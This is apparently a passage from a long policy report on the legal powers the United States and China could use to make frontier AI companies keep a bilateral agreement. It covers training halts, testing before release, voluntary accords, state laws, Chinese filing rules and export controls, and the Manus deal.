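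The government can therefore reply that six of the nine justices didn't rely on the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's article argues that the doctrine looks more tenuous since the ruling. The government would also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. It could argue that an order covering one training run for a few weeks looks less like a major question than a permanent limit on the industry does. Venable (2026) noted that the Court still hasn't settled what counts as major. But an agreement with China would probably need the broader kind of order.

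The company would also claim free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The company could argue that this protection covers a model's answers, and perhaps open weights. It might also object to compulsory reports. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderate certain kinds of content.

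The government would argue that it was regulating what a machine does, not the opinions it expresses. A limit on computing power applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on malware. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment might apply but still upheld the law because Congress was worried about a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data. For incident reports, the government could add that banks and drug makers have long had to disclose accidents and risks. These are good arguments, but officials can undermine them. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's views while punishing it. If a president insulted a company's politics when announcing a training halt, its lawyers could make the same argument.

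The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A half-trained model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it may be almost worthless if the company can't finish training it.

A Supreme Court ruling about gold mines would help the government here. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, because it wanted their miners and equipment for metals that the military needed more. The owners later sued for compensation. In 1958 the Court ruled that the government owed them nothing, because it had stopped them from working the mines but hadn't taken the mines over. The Court relied heavily on the fact that the country was at war, so the ruling might not protect a peacetime order.

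Even if the company won on this point, courts usually won't block an order when the owner can claim compensation afterwards. The training run would stay stopped and the Treasury would pay the company, so Beijing would have no reason to object.

### An order to stop a training run

Suppose the president has agreed with Beijing to halt all training runs above a certain size. One American company is halfway through such a run in Texas. It owns the chips, employs only Americans on the project and plans to sell the model to businesses. It refuses to stop, and Congress hasn't passed a new law.

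Section 705 would let officials ask how large the run is and perhaps inspect the data centre. They would learn that the company was breaking the limit, but the section gives them no power to stop it.

A priority order could stop the training run by taking the chips it needs. If the Pentagon demanded all 100,000 chips that a company was training on, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, it would pay $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. The Pentagon would also need enough real work of its own to use all 100,000 chips, or a judge might conclude that the order was a sham. Using the same tactic against every frontier developer would be extremely expensive.

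An allocation directive comes closest to a power that could bind frontier AI companies. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a directive can stop production or forbid the use of a facility. The War Production Board set a precedent for closing lawful businesses in 1942, when it shut gold mines under a wartime power to allocate resources. Congress put a similar power in the Defense Production Act eight years later.

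A halt meant to leave chips idle would be harder to defend than the closure of the gold mines, which the Board ordered because the country was short of miners and equipment and needed them elsewhere. The president could argue that the halt protects critical infrastructure from a dangerous model, or that defence projects need the chips and electricity. The first argument stretches a law about supplies, and the second works only if the shortage is real. The company would add that the 1950 Act once let presidents requisition private property in return for payment, and that Congress let that power expire in 1953. A directive might hold for a few weeks during a shortage of computing power, but a court would probably strike down an indefinite one whose only purpose was to keep a promise to China.

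IEEPA comes second because it lets a president prohibit the use of property, but it requires a foreign connection, and this company's training run has hardly any. The supply-chain statutes would let the Pentagon refuse to use the finished model and keep contractors from using it in military work, which might matter little to a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The Atomic Energy Act would matter only if the run involved nuclear weapons data, and even then it restricts information rather than computing. The Invention Secrecy Act wouldn't apply unless the company filed for a patent.

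The table below compares these powers for each of the five kinds of commitment. "Arguable" means the government has a reasonable argument, but no court has tested it on a frontier model.

| Commitment | Defense Production Act | IEEPA | Procurement and supply-chain law | Secrecy laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Arguable; stronger for facts about chips and data centres | Yes, for many foreign dealings | Yes, as a condition of a contract | No |
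| Government testing before release | Arguable, through the inspection power | Weak | Yes, as a condition of a contract | No |
| Securing weights and controlling users | Can ask about security; no clear power to set standards | Arguable for foreign users, subject to the exemption for informational materials | Only for work done for the government | Only for nuclear weapons data |
| Withholding or withdrawing a model | Weak; would need an allocation directive | Arguable for foreign users, weak for Americans | Can end government use but not private sales | Can block release of nuclear weapons data |
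| Limiting or stopping training | Closest, through an allocation directive, but probably only during a real shortage | Weak without a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | No | No |

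## Voluntary promises and state laws in the United States

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to show a new model to the government before releasing it. Most of the leading American developers have agreed to do so anyway, under arrangements they could leave. State laws impose a few mandatory duties, although the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state rules on AI.

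### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The administration had briefly considered a much stricter approach, licensing the most powerful models, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An earlier draft of the order gave officials 90 days to review a model. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version allows 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

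According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order required agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together.

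Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause doesn't stop officials from using other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence under export law for two of Anthropic's models.

Officials had until 1 August to design the review process, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration doesn't plan to publish the process. She cites reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities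 that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Even a company's own staff would have limited access to a model during its review.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Washington would find it awkward to ask Beijing to test DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open models before release when it doesn't test American ones.

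A company can refuse to take part without penalty. It might still lose out on government contracts or early access to other companies' models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime". Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* made nearly the opposite complaint, that a voluntary scheme can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". Both could be right, since a developer that wants Pentagon contracts may feel it has to take part, while one with no federal customers can ignore the scheme.

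### Testing agreements and a request to OpenAI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, runs a separate testing programme. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in August 2024, under Biden, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, but Meta did not. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and companies may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

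When the government announced the first two agreements, it called them memoranda of understanding, a form parties usually choose when they don't intend to enforce the terms in court. The agreements give evaluators access to the models, but they don't let CAISI block the release of a model that does badly.

Officials have also made informal requests, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June after receiving one. It agreed soon after Anthropic had reportedly turned down a similar request about Fable and received the export order. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but the order probably influenced its decision.

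### "Believe", "should" and "will"

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

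The accord's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. He found the word "will" only in a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

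He was a little too hard on the accord, which does make a promise, though a vague one. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a closing line about the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

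The accord contains almost none of the five commitments, which is a bigger problem for a deal with China. The auditors report to the company's board, so the government might never see what they find. The published terms don't require a company to submit a model for government testing, keep it off the market or train less.

Martin also thought the accord did not change the companies' incentives. He argued that they will spend more on safety only if the next dollar spent on it earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to its leaked share prospectus, so it can't easily ignore how much its spending earns.

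### When a broken promise becomes illegal

The most direct way to give a promise legal force is to put it in a contract. CFIUS agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and companies sign them because the president can otherwise block their deals. Commerce had similar leverage in June, when Anthropic promised to cooperate on testing in return for the end of the export controls. The accord, by contrast, gave the companies nothing that the government could later take away.

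A contract can also specify terms that a statute doesn't mention, such as the number of days' notice before a launch. But if a company breaks the contract, a court may award money instead of ordering the company to do what it promised. Beijing wouldn't be a party to the contract and would have to rely on Washington to enforce it.

Securities law offers another way to enforce promises. A company that misleads investors about something important to them can face lawsuits and government penalties, so a false claim to have an outside auditor could be expensive for Alphabet or Meta. Companies would probably respond by promising less. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season* advises companies that it may be prudent to describe their climate plans "in aspirational terms" to reduce the risk of liability. Lawyers could give the same advice about AI safety, and the wording "we believe each company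 should" would fit it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive claims even when no investor loses money. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can get an order that makes future violations costly. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

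The FTC has even enforced voluntary promises that came from an international negotiation. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they publicly promised to follow privacy principles that the US government had agreed with the European Commission. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. Europe's top court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor in 2020, largely because of US government surveillance.

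An AI agreement could copy this design. American developers would publicly promise to follow the agreed rules, and the FTC would pursue those that lied about it. The promises would have to be concrete, since it is much easier to prove that a company has no outside auditor than that its controls aren't "robust". The developers would also need a reason to sign up. Companies that joined Safe Harbor could receive European data, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing has no obvious reward for them.

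Under all of these routes, the law mostly punishes a company for saying one thing and doing another, so a company that openly withdraws its promise may not be liable unless a contract holds it to the original terms.

### State laws that companies can't decline

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these promises compulsory. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

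The company decides most of what goes into the framework but must then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially misleading statements about compliance. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar thresholds and duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2025, Anthropic took in $3 million of revenue in less than six hours, on average. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

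SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, would set up an auditing system. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill would give the government itself access to a model. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier safety bill, SB 315.

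### Could California keep a promise to China?

Washington could tell Beijing, without passing a new federal law, that California's SB 53 already requires the largest American developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But California could repeal SB 53, and Congress can't order a state to keep a law on its books, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 in a case about New Jersey's ban on sports betting. A repeal could put the United States in involuntary defection, much as Texas did when it refused to review José Medellín's case.

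Foreign policy also limits what states can do. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma. Congress had given the president flexible powers over sanctions on Burma, and the state law left him with less to bargain with. Three years later, in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*, the Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle claims on such policies through a voluntary fund. The agreement had no clause overriding state law, but five of the nine justices thought the California law interfered with it.

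Neither case seems to threaten SB 53 as it stands. The law concerns safety, doesn't single out any country, and applies to companies that do business in California. It would be at risk if the president made an executive agreement that conflicted with it, for example by promising to keep confidential something that California requires companies to publish. *Garamendi* suggests that such an agreement might override the state law, although the Court later described that decision as one of a narrow group of cases about settling foreign claims. A president may thus find it easier to use an executive agreement to remove a state's rule than to impose a new rule on a company.

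### Washington against the states

The administration has been trying to remove state rules without any such deal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

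Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law. On 1 July 2026 the FTC nevertheless proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

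Pressure on states has worked better than legal argument. Colorado weakened its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable." The bill then died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

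A single federal law would be a better basis for an international promise than a collection of state laws, because the federal government could enforce and change it. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, even OpenAI has proposed turning state frontier AI laws into federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism". The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, so states could still set stricter requirements.

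*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan may go ahead with her bill without her Republican co-sponsor. Trump could veto it. Meanwhile, the administration is trying to weaken some of the few binding rules it could cite in talks with Beijing.

### Which commitments this could support

Incident reporting has the firmest support, because state laws already require it. Testing before release has the next firmest. The United States could honestly promise to test the models of developers that have agreed to it, which covers most of the important ones, but not every frontier model. A company that expected its model to fail would have the strongest reason to drop out.

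SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their own plans for securing model weights but sets no common standard, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by following it. The law also allows companies to publish their weights, so it couldn't support a promise to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

Officials can sometimes get a company to withhold a model by asking, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In September OpenAI also decided on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI made both decisions voluntarily, and neither the testing agreements nor SB 53 lets an official stop a launch. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, is still asking for the government to have that power.

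Limits on training have the least support. If the developers agreed among themselves to train less, they might even break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. Martin thought Trump's signature on the accord could signal that federal enforcers would not act against such an agreement, but state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust suits.

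Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a way around this. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the terms get a defence against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials would have to argue that restraint in AI training counts as national defence, which is a hard argument to make under a law about production. Even if they succeeded, any developer could refuse to join.

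## What Beijing can order an AI company to do

An American developer can turn down a voluntary agreement and sue over a compulsory order, but Chinese companies seldom try either. They can sue a government agency, but Chinese courts don't accept direct challenges to regulations or cases about diplomacy or national defence. Beijing's difficulty is instead that most of its AI rules concern what chatbots tell the public, while an agreement with Washington would concern what the most capable models can do.

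### From a treaty to a domestic rule

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties, and the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee ratify the important ones (China Justice Observer, *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*, 2022). The Standing Committee has about 170 members and does most of the legislature's work between the full Congress's annual sessions. A political commitment like the September 2026 arrangement on AI doesn't need the committee's vote.

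The Communist Party decides earlier. Since January 2023, officials have had to report any treaty that involves vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before they conclude it. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) puts a "central leading body for foreign affairs" in charge of making foreign policy and supervising how others carry it out. That body is a Party commission chaired by Xi. Most of China's ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, therefore happens before anyone signs, and the Standing Committee is very unlikely to vote down a treaty afterwards.

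The *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it (Article 19). On paper this is stricter than American practice, but it probably wouldn't constrain a leadership that controls every institution involved.

A ratified treaty doesn't necessarily bind a Chinese company, because the constitution doesn't specify what force treaties have in domestic law. Some statutes, mostly on commercial matters, require judges to follow a treaty over conflicting domestic law. To join the World Trade Organization, China rewrote its own laws instead, and in 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade cases under those laws. A detailed duty on AI developers would probably need a domestic rule too, as it would in the United States.

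Beijing can write that rule much faster than Washington can. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified the convention first and wrote its domestic rules afterward.

### What a public chatbot needs before launch

The rules that matter most to an AI company's daily business are the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Party under another name.

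Technical guidance from 2024, which became a national standard the next year, fills in the numbers. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether it has to file. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public inside China. The filing duty applies to those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in most general chatbots.
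2. It checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions on 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to ethnic discrimination and copyright infringement. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to pass.
4. It tests refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes ordinary questions about Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids the subject.
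5. It files its security assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes it up to the national office. It files its algorithm separately, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
6. After approval, it displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

Filing works much like licensing, even though the Chinese word for it means putting something on record. Officials test the models themselves and can send an application back.

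By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 of these filings, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call on a filed model had gone through a lighter local registration. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures count neither models nor companies. In the city of Beijing, for example, 109 of 201 registered models were adaptations of others already on the register, according to figures in Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*. The total shows that the regulator can process many filings, but it gives little indication of how many frontier models officials have examined closely.

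After a service launches, officials can still inspect it, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service if the company breaks the rules and won't fix the problem.

### Content and dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of the 31 risks in the test concern content that is illegal, offensive or unfair. A model could pass every question about subversion and still be very good at breaking into a power company's network. The 2024 guidance tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these.

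Later rules have also mostly dealt with content and consumer protection. Since September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) have required companies to label AI-generated material, with both visible labels and labels hidden in the file's data. In November 2026, the National Data Administration proposed that AI companies take reasonable steps to keep their models from producing illegal content, and that companies that do this could face less liability, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

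Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) listed rules on services that imitate human companions among the regulator's plans at the end of 2025, and the rules took effect well under a year later, on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached. This is good evidence that Beijing can get large companies to remove a feature. But neither company depended on that feature, so it's weaker evidence that Beijing could make them give up a flagship model.

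The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing frontier safety. It added an article that commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, and it raised the top fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. But the new article does not specifically require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

Several less binding documents address them, or will. Version 3.0 of the government's AI safety framework, issued in September 2026, covers the risks of autonomous agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework sets out principles and carries no penalties. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort to build a standard safety test for large models, partly to address data leaks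 and hallucinations (confident false answers).

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised safety standards covering AI models from development to use. He also said developers must disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. These are still plans, though they could become real capability rules.

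### The new export controls

China's closest thing to a binding rule on frontier models comes from its export law. Beijing has used that law on software before, adding recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies in 2020 while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed 40 more additions, 23 of them AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The additions include model weights, source code and chip designs. The ministry's spokesperson said one purpose was to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi told Trump something similar in Shenzhen a month later.

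ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the controls if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. No released Chinese model had reached that by late October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four recent Chinese models do, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
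- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or safety. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

The licences are only a proposal, but the ministry made companies start registering the listed exports at once. It had never attached such a duty to a draft before. Officials will therefore learn what companies are sending abroad before they decide what to restrict.

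Under the draft, a company that deployed a covered model overseas would be exporting technology. Beijing is trying to set out this broader definition of an export in advance, whereas the US Commerce Department had to stretch its own definition in June to cover Anthropic's foreign users.

The draft is much weaker on open weights. Technology that is already public stays outside the controls, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk noted that this gives companies a reason to publish their biggest models before the rule becomes final. That would be a serious flaw if the aim were to keep dangerous models from spreading, but the draft seems intended at least as much to keep foreigners from acquiring Chinese technology.

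### Training and internal use

The 2023 measures expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could train a model far more capable than any on the market and run it on its own servers for its own engineers without having to file anything. The exemption covers some of the most worrying uses of a frontier model, such as helping to build its successor.

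General laws on data, secrecy and computer crime still apply inside the company. The system of ethics reviews, in force since December 2023, is probably the closest thing to a rule on training itself. Organisations doing sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee, and some projects also need a review by outside experts. These include work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put people's safety or health at risk. The reviewers could object to a project, but the system does not limit computing power or provide inspectors to watch training runs. No published Chinese rule appears to require permission to start a training run.

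A comprehensive AI law could fill the gap, but China isn't close to passing one. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on such a law, while the Standing Committee's plan listed it among projects for research and drafting. In the headline, the newspaper advises lawmakers to give innovation and development a prominent place in the law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed in November that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

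### Pressure without an AI law

Officials also have ways of influencing a company that don't depend on AI rules.

Private companies with at least three Party members are supposed to have a Party organisation, and large technology companies have Party committees. But it's hard to find a public case in which a committee overruled a technology company's managers by itself. In April 2018, it was regulators who ordered ByteDance to shut down its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day, promising to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee gave him a way to show loyalty after the order.

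The state sometimes buys a golden share, a very small stake in a company that comes with special rights. In 2021 a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote him, but he can see what the company is planning and tell the regulator. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou in 2023. Both deals seem to have been aimed at media and online content.

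State funds also invest on a larger scale. DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first funding round, in June 2026. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. China's national AI fund was the only exception: it got voting rights and can sell early, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. But the fund invested about $150 million, which is roughly 0.3% of the company at DeepSeek's valuation, so its special terms probably give officials more information about DeepSeek than influence over its decisions.

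Officials can also pressure individual employees. In March 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. If the report is right, the government was using the employer to control staff who had broken no law.

Chinese regulators can also tell a company what to buy. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip, according to the Financial Times. No published regulation banned the chip. Of the regulators' informal powers, this is the closest to a limit on training, because control over a company's chip purchases gives them some say in how much it can train.

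### How Beijing undid a sale to Meta

Beijing used both formal and informal pressure in the best-documented case, that of Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research. Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion, and neither company had asked Beijing for permission, according to The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*.

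In January, China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry into Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In March, officials called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and later barred them from leaving the country, five people told Reuters (*China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, Business Standard). On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal.

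Beijing blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus under a 2021 system for reviewing foreign investments that might threaten national security. It claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore business, because an older affiliate, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was still a Chinese company, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*. Security review decisions are final under China's foreign investment law, so Meta couldn't have asked a Chinese court to overturn this one.

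One person told the Financial Times that it was hard to unwind a finished deal and that the order was mostly a warning to others, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

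Beijing took about three and a half months to undo an American buyer's completed purchase of Manus, a Singapore company. The exit ban must have helped. The case is a less useful precedent for frontier AI than it looks, because Manus doesn't train its own models and everybody could see who owned it. To stop a training run, officials would have to know about it and understand what it involved.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

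These means of pressure don't affect every developer equally. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all train models near the Chinese frontier, but their owners and weak points are quite different.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Liang Wenfeng, the founder | Senior managers, who nominate most of the board | The founders and their associates are the largest shareholder group |
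| State shareholding | National AI fund, with votes; more state-backed institutions since October 2026 | Golden share in one subsidiary | Funds backed by several city governments |
| Where pressure works best | Founder, staff, supply of chips | Fines, permission for share sales, its many other businesses | State shareholders, permission to raise money, government customers |
| Where it works less well | Few other businesses to penalise | Too large to damage casually | Its state investors also want a return |

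Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the June round and put in about $3 billion of his own money to keep control, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The national fund at one stage planned to lead that round but ended up with a small part of it. A later round of nearly $16 billion included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, so the state's financial interest has probably grown. For now, an order to DeepSeek is in effect an order to Liang, which makes it simple to deliver but would leave officials heavily dependent on his cooperation.

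Alibaba has far more to lose. In November 2020, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, they summoned him and stopped the record share sale of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate. The following April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominance of online shopping. An official who could threaten Alibaba's shopping, payments and cloud businesses wouldn't need an AI rule to make it stop training a model. The state's golden share in Alibaba's Guangzhou subsidiary would be little help, because that subsidiary has no obvious connection with the team that builds Qwen.

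Zhipu looks like the easiest company for Beijing to influence through ownership. In March 2025 alone, investors tied to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into it. It has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and China's securities regulator has to clear its overseas share sales. But the three city governments are separate owners that each want local jobs and a profit on their shares, and none has a reason to halt the company's research unless Beijing insists.

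The proposed export controls would also affect the three companies differently. Alibaba's largest models already meet the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. DeepSeek and Zhipu had no model that large in October, and each would come under the controls only if one of its models made a top-ten list.

### What this covers of the five commitments

Incident reporting would be the simplest to arrange. China already has rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, and its agencies can ask a company for information without having to prove that a statute authorises each request.

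Beijing is ahead of Washington on government testing before release in one respect, because Chinese developers must already submit their public AI services for approval, while American companies can opt out of testing. In principle, Beijing could fairly easily add tests of a model's hacking ability or biological knowledge to that process. The process would still not cover models that a company keeps for itself or offers only abroad.

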